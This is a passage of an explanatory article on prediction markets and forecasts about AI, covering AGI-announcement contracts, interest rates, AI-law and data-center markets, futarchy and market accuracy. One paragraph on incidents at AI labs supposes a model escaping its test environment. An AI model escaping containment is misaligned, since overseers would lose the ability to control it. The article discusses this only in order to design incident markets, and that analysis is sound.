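A second question, on "weakly general" AI, has easier tests and doesn't require a robot. The tests are a shorter kind of Turing test, a language puzzle, the mathematics section of the SAT and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which the system must learn from less than 100 hours of play.

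Neither of these questions depends on whether a company uses the word AGI, so Brockman's statement could not resolve them. But their answers do depend on the particular tests. A system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't handle small plastic parts would leave the main question open, so a forecast for that question is partly a forecast about robotics. Someone also has to run the tests. A lab with a capable model may see no point in organizing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which could delay resolution until well after the model could have passed.

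Metaculus also asks about the circumstances and consequences of AGI. In July 2026, its forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Their central estimate for the share of Americans in work at that point was 39.7%, compared with about 60% in recent years. However, only 28 people had answered that question, and the range they gave was 17.7% to 55.6%.

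The Metaculus dates and the Kalshi prices therefore can't be used to check each other. The same news could justify both a later Metaculus date and a higher Kalshi price, for instance if OpenAI had started using the term "AGI" more loosely while robots were still clumsy.

### Do the prices agree with each other?

The contracts in Kalshi's own group share a wording and differ only in the deadline, so their prices can be checked against each other. An announcement before 2028 is also an announcement before 2030, so the later contract must cost at least as much, and the April prices are consistent with this.

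The prices also imply a steady rate from 2027 onward. If OpenAI had made no announcement by the end of 2026, the chance of one in 2027 would be (0.26 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 13%. With none by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the following two years would be (0.44 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. The rate is higher for the rest of 2026, when a 15% chance over about eight and a half months works out to about 20% a year. Traders may have thought an announcement was especially likely around the next big release, or the price may have been a little high, as low prices often are.

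In June 2026, Kalshi's contract for an AGI announcement before 2030 was quoted higher than the one for before 2031. Both figures can't be right as probabilities. If people could have traded at both prices, anyone could have locked in a profit. For example, if the earlier contract stood at 46 cents and the later one at 42, a trader could buy Yes on the later deadline for 42 cents and No on the earlier one for 54, spending 96 cents in total.

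| OpenAI's announcement | Yes, before 2031 | No, before 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| During 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She gets back at least a dollar whatever happens. But a displayed price is often that of the last trade, which may be weeks old. The 46 cents might date from May and the 42 cents from June, after traders had become less optimistic. Traders might now be bidding 36 cents and asking 42 for the earlier contract, and bidding 39 and asking 45 for the later one. At those prices she would pay 45 cents for the later Yes and 64 for the earlier No, or $1.09 for a pair that might return only $1.

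Even a real gap might not be worth closing. In the first version, she earns 4 cents on 96 cents and may have to wait three and a half years for it. That is a return of about 1.2% a year before fees, and a savings account could easily pay more.

A price on Polymarket can be based on very little trading. According to Struct, 504 traders had traded $78,000 on its 2026 contract by mid-June 2026, compared with 1,000 traders and $358,000 over the whole life of the 2025 version. The latest entries in Polymarket's June log make up eleven trades over about six days, for roughly 330 contracts with a combined face value of $330. The seller in every trade was one of two accounts. One kept offering Yes at 13 cents, and the other kept offering No at 88 cents, which is equivalent to bidding 12 cents for Yes.

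Neither account bought anything during that period, and none of the eleven trades created a new pair of contracts. In five of them, a Yes holder and a No holder both sold, so Polymarket could cancel their contracts against each other and return the dollar behind each pair. The quoted probability of 12 to 13% that week largely reflected the prices at which two people were willing to sell their contracts.

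### The cost of waiting

One reason to avoid a long-dated contract is that it ties up money. Suppose a trader thinks Yes has a 50% chance on a contract that settles in three years, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in three years is worth 1 / 1.04³ to her today, or about 89 cents, so a 50% chance of it is worth about 44 cents. She won't pay more than that for Yes. No is also worth 44 cents to her, and buying No at 44 is the same as selling Yes at 56. If Yes trades between 44 and 56 cents, she keeps her money in the bank, even though the price may differ from her estimate by as much as six points.

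In general, if *q* is her probability and *d* is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, she stays out whenever the price is between

*qd* and 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*.

The width of this band is 1 − *d*, whatever her probability. It depends only on the interest rate and the wait.

| Years to settlement | Value today of $1, at 4% | Prices at which a trader who believes 50% stays out |
|---|---|---|
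| 1 | 96¢ | 48¢ to 52¢ |
| 3 | 89¢ | 44¢ to 56¢ |
| 5 | 82¢ | 41¢ to 59¢ |
| 10 | 68¢ | 34¢ to 66¢ |

If positions earned no interest, a long-dated price would reveal little about what traders believe. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2030 was priced at 44 cents in April 2026, with up to 3.7 years to wait. Without interest, anyone who put the probability between 35% and 51% would have had no reason to trade at that price.

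Yes and No holders may not wait equally long to be paid. Another of Kalshi's OpenAI contracts expires early if the event happens. If the AGI contracts work the same way, Yes pays out soon after an announcement, while No pays out only at the deadline. In the three-year example, with the announcement equally likely at any time, Yes would be worth about 47 cents instead of 44, and No would still be worth 44. The band would then run from 47 to 56 cents, shifting prices slightly towards Yes.

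The band nearly disappears if the venue pays interest on open positions, as Kalshi does. Kalshi initially paid 4.05%, explaining that customers would no longer have to choose between earning interest and making a trade. It now pays 3.50% on both cash and positions, with positions valued at the last traded price. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point a year. Over three years, her band shrinks from 11 cents wide to about 1.4, running from just above 49 cents to just below 51. At Kalshi's current rate, the April price of 44 cents would correspond to beliefs between about 43% and 45%.

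Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time, so traders can't count on earning interest for three years. Still, traders with enough money to correct a price are the most likely to qualify. The main obstacle on Kalshi is therefore more likely to be the bid-ask spread than the wait for the market to resolve.

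In March 2026, Polymarket was paying a 4.00% "holding reward" on only 13 named events, to keep long-term prices accurate. All were political, such as the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027, so the AGI contract didn't qualify. In June, with about half a year to run, that contract had a band only about 2 cents wide, so the lack of a reward can't have distorted its price much. Without the reward, a Polymarket contract on AGI by 2035 would have a much wider band.

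### What a dollar is worth if Yes wins

Interest can compensate a trader for the wait, but it can't compensate her for a change in what money is worth to her. Suppose she thinks a transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it does, she expects the economy to grow so fast that she'll be rich anyway, and one more dollar will matter half as much to her as it would otherwise. She will pay less than 50 cents for a dollar that arrives only in that world. If *m* is the value of a dollar when Yes wins, relative to its value when No wins, the fair price to her is

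*qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 50% and *m* is one half, the price is 33 cents. If *m* is one tenth, it is 9 cents. If she expects Yes to mean human extinction, *m* is zero, so the price is zero however likely she thinks Yes is. The market would therefore show the same price whether its traders were certain of extinction or thought it impossible.

The effect can also run the other way. A translator who expects to lose her job to AGI would value a dollar more in a world with AGI than in one without it. If that dollar were worth twice as much to her, she would pay 67 cents for a contract she gave a 50% chance, as insurance. The Metaculus estimate that fewer than 40% of Americans would be in work five years after AGI suggests there could be many people in her position. So no simple correction can turn the price of such a contract back into a probability, because one would have to know who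 was trading and what each of them expected to own and earn after AGI.

This objection is much weaker against the contracts that Kalshi and Polymarket list. They pay on an announcement, and a dollar bought the same things on September 4, 2026, as it had before Brockman's briefing. Money loses its value only if something much larger happens at about the same time. Contract designers therefore face a trade-off. An announcement is a poor measure of AGI, but winners can still spend what they are paid. A contract that paid only after AI had transformed the economy would measure the right thing, but nobody knows what the money would be worth by then.

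Part of the problem remains even when no money is involved. The Brier score normally rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. But if the answer to Metaculus's question about extinction is yes, nobody will be left to score her. Her score counts only if people survive, and in that case the best forecast is 0%. Someone who cares only about her record should therefore enter 0%, even if she thinks extinction is likely. The 1% forecast suggests that some of the 168 respondents care about something else, but the scoring gives no reason to trust the figure.

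A bet on the end of the world can be structured as a loan, so that the pessimist is paid first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky is to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. That is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky discounts future money at a real rate of 2% a year, a certain repayment of $200 would have a 2017 value of about $155, so the deal is worth taking if he thinks the probability of doom is above about 35%. Caplan takes the risk that Yudkowsky won't or can't pay. Lenders and borrowers make similar bargains every day in the bond market, which is why some economists have looked there for forecasts of AI.

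### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make the case in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the standard model,

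*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *g*/*σ*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another.

To see how strong the effect should be, let *ρ* be 1% and *σ* be 1, the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz used for their traders. If everyone expects consumption to grow at 2% a year, the ten-year real rate is about 3%. If people instead see a 20% chance that AI will make them ten times as rich within the decade, and otherwise expect the same 2% growth, the rate rises to 4.9%. If the 20% chance is of extinction, it rises to 5.2%. Because both prospects raise the rate by nearly the same amount, it is a useful signal that investors expect transformative AI, but it doesn't show whether they expect the outcome to be good or bad.

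Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first applied the argument in January 2023, when the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%. They concluded that markets were not pricing in a high probability of transformative AI, aligned or unaligned, in the next 30 years. The argument depends on a link between expected growth and real rates, and their later paper adds evidence for it. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations in many countries, they found that long-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth.

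Bond markets have some clear advantages over the AGI contracts. They involve trillions of dollars instead of thousands, and there is no wording to dispute. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise, and if others come round to her view she profits when bond prices fall, perhaps years before any AI arrives and while money is still useful. (A holder of a Kalshi contract can also sell early, if she finds a buyer.)

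In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea on changes in rates instead of their level, using US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks. The drop occurred in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds, mostly at long maturities. In the paper's simple model, such a fall means that investors expected slower consumption growth, or thought extremes such as extinction and an economy without scarcity were less likely, or both.

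That result is surprising, but it doesn't show that investors thought transformative AI was unlikely. Yields react only to news that investors hadn't foreseen. If investors had expected a stronger model than the one released, the release could have lowered their estimate of the chance of transformative AI and still left it high. Two years of releases is also a small sample for studying weeks-long movements in bond yields, since inflation figures and central banks affect yields too. The study is better evidence that AI news affects bond yields than it is of investors' beliefs about AI.

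A more basic objection is that the standard model treats everyone as one representative household that shares in the growth. Real workers may expect AI to push down their wages while the owners of capital get rich. They would then have a strong reason to save more now, to own some capital before that happens, and their saving would hold interest rates down. The translator who bought Yes as insurance might buy bonds for the same reason. It is an open question how much people would save for this reason, but if they saved enough, rates could stay low even if many people believed AGI was near.

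High rates are also ambiguous. Government deficits raise them, and so does heavy borrowing to build data centers, which requires only that companies expect AI to be profitable. A rise from 2% to 4% could reflect a sizable chance of transformation or none. Few of the pension funds, insurers and central banks that hold long-term bonds bought them because of a view about AI. An investor who disagrees with them may hold a losing position for years before they notice, so the market can be slow to reflect even a well-founded belief.

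Share prices are harder to interpret, although they look like a more direct signal. A share is worth its company's future profits, discounted at the going interest rate. Rapid AI-driven growth would raise profits, which pushes the price up, but it would also raise the interest rate, which pushes the price down. A serious risk of extinction would lower the price too. Shareholders might also miss out on most of the gains if competition passed them to customers or a government took control of the leading lab. And a chip maker's shares can soar because investors expect ten years of strong ordinary sales, even if they don't expect AGI.

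## Are there markets on AI laws and on AI's effects?

A contract on an AI law is easier to interpret than a bond yield, because it pays on one event that public records can confirm. Kalshi and Polymarket have listed contracts on federal AI legislation and bans on new data centers, and Kalshi has also listed contracts on layoffs and productivity. Most AI policy contracts attract little trading. Asterisk counted 1,710 policy markets on the two venues with $1.42 billion in trading, but nearly half of that trading was on a government shutdown, a nomination to chair the Federal Reserve and a ban on TikTok. The median policy market drew about $30,000 in late 2025. Kalshi's contract on federal AI regulation had drawn $7,123 by June 3, 2026.

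### Federal AI laws

That contract, "AI regulation by 2027", pays if a bill restricting products that use large language models becomes law by January 1, 2027. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* copies the rules in full. A qualifying law must ban the creation of such products, limit how developers train them, prevent certain uses, or restrict trade in them with foreigners. A trade restriction must be specific to AI, so a blanket ban on exports to one country wouldn't count. On a plain reading, a law that restricted only chip exports wouldn't count either.

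Polymarket's contract, "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027", has much the same content. According to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, it covers bans on creation or release and limits on training or use. It leaves out trade and adds any requirement for human oversight of AI systems. The word "safety" appears only in the title, so the contract should still pay if Congress stopped companies from using chatbots to handle complaints purely to protect call-center jobs. The bill must also be "signed into federal law", which could cause a dispute if Congress overrode a veto.

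On June 3, 2026, Yes stood at 17% on Kalshi and 9% on Polymarket. As with the best-model contracts, a trader could lose money betting on the gap between the venues. Buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi cost 92 cents in total, but both bets would lose if Congress restricted only trade in AI products. Kalshi's contract also had just $31 of trading in the previous day.

Both prices had fallen during the spring. Kalshi's contract was at 32% in about March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and Polymarket's was at 30 cents in mid-May, according to Orrery. Polymarket's fall, of 21 points in about three weeks, may not reflect bad news from Congress. Orrery's log for a single day in May shows at least nine separate rises of 3 to 9.5 points, each ending between 26 and 28 cents, so the price must have dropped back each time. The site showed no recent trades, and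 a few people moving their offers could have produced much of that movement.

Polymarket ran the same contract for 2025. It drew $110,000 from 499 traders, according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, and resolved No.

Forecasting platforms without trading have asked broader questions. In summer 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had a forecast of 21% from 820 people. The president can issue an order without Congress, so it makes sense that this figure is higher than Polymarket's. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question for 2025, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, covered laws "substantively regulating" AI. Its rules set out what such a law must contain and what would not be enough, and left staff to judge other cases by the "spirit" of the phrase.

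Manifold has a play-money market on whether Congress will override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the block before the president signed the bill that July, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24% at some point after November 19, 2025, the day its creator ruled that executive orders wouldn't count. That December, President Trump signed an order that empowered the Attorney General to sue states over AI rules she considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). The order could weaken state laws considerably without affecting the market's result. A federal law that penalized states for regulating AI would count, even if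 it didn't forbid them to.

### Data-center bans

Contracts on data centers show how much a question's scope can affect its price. Polymarket asked whether a bill suspending approvals for new AI data centers "anywhere in the United States" would be "passed into law" by the end of 2026. The price was 25.5% around mid-March, according to PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. By mid-May it had reached 93%, with $50,290 traded in total, according to Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*.

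In between, the best-known attempt at a statewide ban failed. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. Its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On the same day, she signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. That law wouldn't count because it doesn't restrict anyone from building a data center.

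The 93% makes more sense if traders thought a city or county ban would qualify. Polymarket's page mentioned a recent pause in Oklahoma City. If a local pause plainly counted, the contract should already have paid out, so part of the remaining 7% may have been doubt about the wording. Kalshi's contract requires a statewide moratorium. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026) reports that it showed 54% in June. That figure is only a rough guide, because the best bid was 47 cents and the best ask was 52. Anyone could have bought below the displayed probability, although only about $30 was on offer.

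On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centers. It stops projects for up to a year while the state writes energy and environmental rules (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by executive order (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). An order isn't a bill, so on a plain reading it doesn't satisfy Polymarket's rule, and a trader who correctly predicted the moratorium could still have lost money. Kalshi's rule requires that a moratorium "has become law", so a trader there would have to check how the full terms define enactment.

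### Jobs and productivity

Unlike laws, AI's effects on the economy have no text or date, so contract writers usually substitute a published statistic.

One Kalshi contract asked whether "Artificial Intelligence" would be the top reason for job cuts in the May 2026 report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. The price was 69% on June 3, with $21,000 traded, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI be the #1 reason for job cuts in May?*. The rules specify the table and the row, count a tie as Yes, and exclude later corrections, though Kalshi's data feed listed a Bureau of Labor Statistics release as the source. The table records the reasons employers gave, which may not be the real ones. A company that hired too many people may say instead that AI has made it more efficient, and another may replace staff with software and call it restructuring. AI could also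 come first in a month when it accounted for few cuts, if every other reason accounted for fewer.

A much larger contract, which doesn't mention AI, pays if the US information sector has more than 447,000 layoffs in 2026. It cost 88.9 cents in spring 2026, according to Robinhood's *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025*. Finance Magnates' *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* put trading in the tech-layoffs market at over $30 million, about three times the trading in Kalshi's best-model contracts from January to October. The contract counts layoffs for any reason, and companies had attributed only about 20% of the year's confirmed tech layoffs to AI. The information sector is also an imperfect match for "tech", because it includes film, publishing and broadcasting, while official statistics put many programmers in other industries.

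Kalshi's productivity contracts have a cleaner measure and a long wait. They pay if output per hour in US nonfarm business grows faster than a given rate, compounded from 2026 to 2031. On November 18, 2026, traders gave a 60% chance of growth above 2% a year and 36% of growth above 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026). A straight line between the two prices reaches 50% at

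2 + 0.5 × (60 − 50) / (60 − 36) = 2.2% a year.

Productivity has also grown by 2.2% a year since 1947, and at the same rate since the end of 2019. Kalshi presents the market as a question about AI, but the price doesn't show how much traders expect AI to raise growth, because the contract has no comparison with a world without AI. The same price could mean that traders expect AI to change little, or that they expect it to give a large boost to growth that would otherwise return to the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019.

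Measuring over five years reduces the noise. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revised growth for 2025 from 2.1% to 2.3%. A 0.2-point error in the last year would move the five-year rate by only about 0.04 points, but it could easily change the outcome of a contract on a single year. However, the 2031 figure can't appear before 2032, which is too late for anyone deciding now how to prepare for AI.

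Some Manifold users have written questions that require AI to be the cause of an economic change. *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* had a price of 26%, on very little trading. Ireland's statisticians first reported growth of 26% for 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper, although the market's description says that no developed country has ever grown at 20 to 30% a year. If AI companies moved their patents to Ireland in 2029, its reported growth might pass 20% again, and someone would have to decide whether that was "due to AI". Another Manifold market, *By 2028, will there be a visible break*, concerns GDP, unemployment and productivity. One trader bet on No partly because he doubted that any single technology had caused such a break since the industrial revolution. He and a trader who expected rapid growth could look at the same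 chart and still disagree about the result.

### Incidents at AI labs

In September 2026, an evaluations lead at Google DeepMind called for markets on incidents at AI labs. The cause of an incident is often easier to establish than the cause of a rise in unemployment, since investigators may have logs of what a model did, but the lab usually holds those logs. A contract that paid "if a model escapes its test environment" would in practice pay if the lab admitted the escape, so a fall in the price could mean that traders expected safer models or more secretive companies. A count of published incidents would also depend on what labs disclose, and would make the most open lab look the most dangerous. A contract could rely on reports that the law requires labs to file, but its price would depend on how the law defines an incident and how well labs comply.

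### Pricing the effect of a policy

People who follow AI policy often care more about what a law would do than whether it will pass. One way to estimate the effect of a government action is to watch how related market prices change. In early 2026, the US government named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm. Astral Codex Ten looked at a derivative that tracks the company's expected value at its stock-market listing. That expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

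Astral Codex Ten concluded that the designation had no effect. The second market fits that conclusion less well, since it ended seven points lower. Traders may also have expected the government to back down, in which case the recovery is little evidence of what a lasting designation would do. The method also works only after a decision has been made, so it can't inform that decision.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed getting the estimate beforehand from a conditional market, which prices an outcome on the assumption that a particular decision is made. His *Conditional Markets* describes one that splits a dollar into four contracts. If the decision is whether to move troops and the outcome is war, the contracts pay $1 for war after a move, no war after a move, war without a move, and no war without a move. Exactly one of them will pay. Dividing the price of the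 "war after a move" contract by the combined price of the two contracts that pay after a move gives the probability of war if the troops move. The same calculation with the other two contracts gives the probability of war if they don't. A general can then compare the two probabilities before deciding.

Venues can offer the same bet more simply by refunding every trade if the condition isn't met. Hanson suggested that an aid agency could use such markets to fund the water project with the largest predicted fall in deaths, and that investors could use them to compare a company's expected share price with and without its chief executive (Open Philanthropy, 2014). He had set out the idea in 1999, and he later named its use in government "futarchy". Under futarchy, voters would choose how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices indicated would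 raise it.

### When the gap is misleading

Suppose Congress is considering a law that would require licenses for the most capable AI models, and traders bet on whether a serious AI incident will follow within two years. Nobody knows yet whether the next models will be dangerous or tame, and each is equally likely. If they turn out to be dangerous, Congress will probably notice and pass the law. In either case the law cuts the chance of an incident by ten percentage points. Here is what happens, on average, in 100 such futures:

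| Next models | Law passes | Incidents with the law | No law | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (50) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Tame (50) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Total (100) | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

The contract on "incident and law" is worth 21 cents and the one on "law" is worth 50, so the conditional price is 21/50, or 42 cents. Without the law it is 14/50, or 28 cents. Passing the law in all 100 futures would give 30 incidents and passing it in none would give 40, so licensing lowers the risk by 10 points. But a senator who compared the two conditional prices would conclude that it raises the risk by 14 points.

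The traders are pricing the contract correctly. If the conditional price with the law were 30 cents, the right answer to the senator's question, a trader who understood the table would buy, because incidents follow the law 42% of the time. Her profit depends on what happens in the futures where Congress acts, and most of those have dangerous models.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, compares this with vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest the vitamin itself has at most a small effect. In a market on whether someone will die, the price should still be lower if the person has high vitamin D. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes a society that makes the wrong choice because it trusts conditional markets in the 2016 US election.

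Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias, and has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises only if traders set the prices, new information then comes out, and that information influences the decision. The licensing example has all three steps. If traders already knew the models were dangerous, the prices would be 50 cents with the law and 60 without it. If they knew the models were tame, the prices would be 10 and 20. In both cases the gap would correctly show a ten-point benefit. So the size of the bias depends on how much the decision-makers will learn that traders don't already know, which could be a lot for an AI law debated over many months.

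### Possible remedies

Hanson's main remedies aim to close that gap in knowledge. One is to let the decision-makers trade, so that prices reflect their knowledge before they act, although insider rules usually forbid such trading. The other is to let market prices determine the decision. If Congress promised to follow the prices at noon on a certain day, nothing it learned afterwards could change the decision.

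*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the second remedy doesn't remove the bias. Trades on the rejected option are refunded, so traders need only consider cases in which the market approves the policy. The market will approve it when other traders have favorable information, but some of that information may be about the economy in general rather than the policy. A useless policy that people associate with good times could therefore win. According to the essay, the bias is probably worst when traders' private estimates are noisy and far apart, which is also when a market ought to be most useful for combining them. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare once the market or informed insiders control the decision. The disagreement is partly about how often real decisions resemble the critics' examples, which examples alone can't show.

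Randomization would solve the problem in principle. Congress could announce that a lottery will create a 1-in-20 chance of a coin toss deciding whether the license law passes, and that conditional bets will count only if the coin is tossed. The toss doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are, so the prices should be 30 cents with the law and 40 cents without it.

It is hard to pay people enough to trade. Suppose the price with the law is 20 cents, and a trader knows it should be 30. Her bet counts only if the lottery is triggered and the coin flip selects the law, a probability of 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%. Her expected profit is a quarter of a cent per contract. If the venue holds her 20 cents for a year without interest, she gives up 0.8 cents that she could have earned at 4%. She would earn more if the lottery were more frequent, but then more laws would be decided by chance, and no legislature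 is likely to agree to that.

As an easier but partial fix, statisticians would suggest adding the hidden factor to the conditions. Separate markets for dangerous and tame models would each show the true ten-point gap. But someone has to think of the factor first and write a rule for deciding which kind of model has arrived. Every extra condition also spreads the same traders over more contracts, worsening the thin trading that Hanson lists among the problems with conditional markets. At Kalshi's June price of 17% for a federal AI law, a bet on what would follow such a law would be refunded about five times out of six.

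Metaculus has tried conditional questions with no money at stake. Its former chief technology officer writes in Asterisk that the people who use forecasts haven't adopted these questions and that forecasters face serious technical barriers to answering them.

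## How accurate have prices on AI events been?

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution. It counted a market as correct if the price was on the right side of 50 cents. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that 74% of the Yes/No markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 resolved No, so pricing Yes below 50 cents in every market would have been correct about three times in four.

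AI contracts inflate this measure even more. Polymarket listed 15 possible winners for June 2026 as of June 15, according to CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026). If a favorite priced above 50 cents loses, only its contract and the winner's count as wrong. The other 13 count as correct, so accuracy is 87% even though traders picked the wrong company.

Fan and colleagues prefer to measure recall, the share of events that traders had priced at 50 cents or more before they happened. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, recall was 56% one day before the first news report. It was 100% for the study's 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. A model release is usually more like the geopolitical events, because the lab picks the date and may not announce it beforehand.

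The study also separates what traders know about whether an event will happen from what they know about when. A week before the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75. Traders therefore thought a strike likely, but gave it only a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) of coming that week if it came by December 31. Across 282 sets of contracts with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. If markets on AI release dates behave the same way, the price for the last deadline in a set deserves more trust than the differences between prices for earlier deadlines.

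### Elections, weather and interest rates

Comparing prices with other forecasts on the same questions is a better test. In the 2024 US election, Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the main poll-based models nationally, but less accurate than one of them in thinly traded House races. Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and that half were under 30. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Trading by a narrow demographic group is therefore not in itself a good reason to distrust a price on AI, as long as enough of the money comes from people trading for profit.

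Weather markets provide a much larger sample, covering 7,590 city-days. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used Kalshi contracts on ranges such as 82–83°F to work out the daily high that traders expected, on average, in each of seven US cities. After the first hour of trading, on the day before the temperature was measured, the market's typical (root-mean-square) error was 2.44°F. The best public forecast, the National Blend of Models, had an error of 2.70°F, about 10% higher. The market was more accurate in six cities but not in Miami, where the weather is easier to forecast. Against a weighted combination of six public forecasts, its advantage fell to 3%.

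Traders can read the public forecasts before they bet, so they only need to correct the mistakes in them. Crosier's evidence suggests that they do correct them. Revisions to the National Blend moved towards the market's figure about four times as far as the market moved towards the revisions.

Even a busy market's prices can be less accurate than skilled forecasters' predictions. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong records, compared its forecasts of central-bank decisions with Polymarket's prices. Its forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 over 1,756 daily forecasts, and Polymarket had 0.159 (lower is better). However, the company was testing its own product, and many of the daily forecasts were about the same meetings.

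Only some of this carries over to AI. A temperature trader starts from an official forecast and learns the result the next day. A trader in Polymarket's monthly best-model contract gets 12 results a year and has no official forecast of Google's next release. A handful of companies can also change the outcome by delaying a model. AI markets involve less money, too. The June contract had drawn $15 million in volume by June 15, but its open interest, the money at stake, was $819,000.

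Many AI contracts are far smaller than that, and Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts suggest that prices on small contracts may be unreliable. Those contracts averaged $8,000, according to Asterisk. One of them, on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in a week in December 2021, traded at 3% one week before the Omicron variant arrived and resolved Yes.

### What is known about technology contracts

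*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) comes closest to measuring how accurate prices on AI events have been. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted Polymarket's trades by category. The technology category included 3,656 markets that resolved by March 29, 2026, but did not separate AI from other technology. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

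Technology contracts bought below 10 cents lost 20.7% on average (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 35.7%), while those bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.8% (0.5% to 1.2%). At those rates, a contract priced at 5 cents was worth about 4 cents, and one priced at 95 cents was worth nearly 96. These averages weight every market equally. When weighted by money spent, the loss on contracts below 10 cents was similar, at 18.9%, but the confidence interval included zero.

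The results also depend on whether each contract or each event counts equally. Across all of Polymarket, longshots lost 6.3% with contracts weighted equally but gained 4.1% with events weighted equally. Weighting events equally could also shrink or reverse the technology figure, because a monthly question about the best AI model is one event with about 15 contracts, nearly all of which must lose.

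Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The paper has no technology category. Technology launches fall under "Other", along with celebrity news and memes. Its most relevant finding is that prices far from resolution tend to be too close to 50%. Leaving aside any general tilt towards Yes or No, Le models the relation as

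true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*,

where *b* is 1 if prices are calibrated and above 1 if they are too cautious. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before resolution. At 1.32, a 70-cent contract wins about 75% of the time. In politics, the worst category, *b* reached 1.83 between two days and a month before resolution, and 70 cents meant about 83%.

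Both studies suggest that favorites are slightly underpriced. In December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best AI model at the end of March. Raising that forecast to 80% to adjust for the underpricing would have made it less accurate, because Google lost.

### Six AI prices, scored

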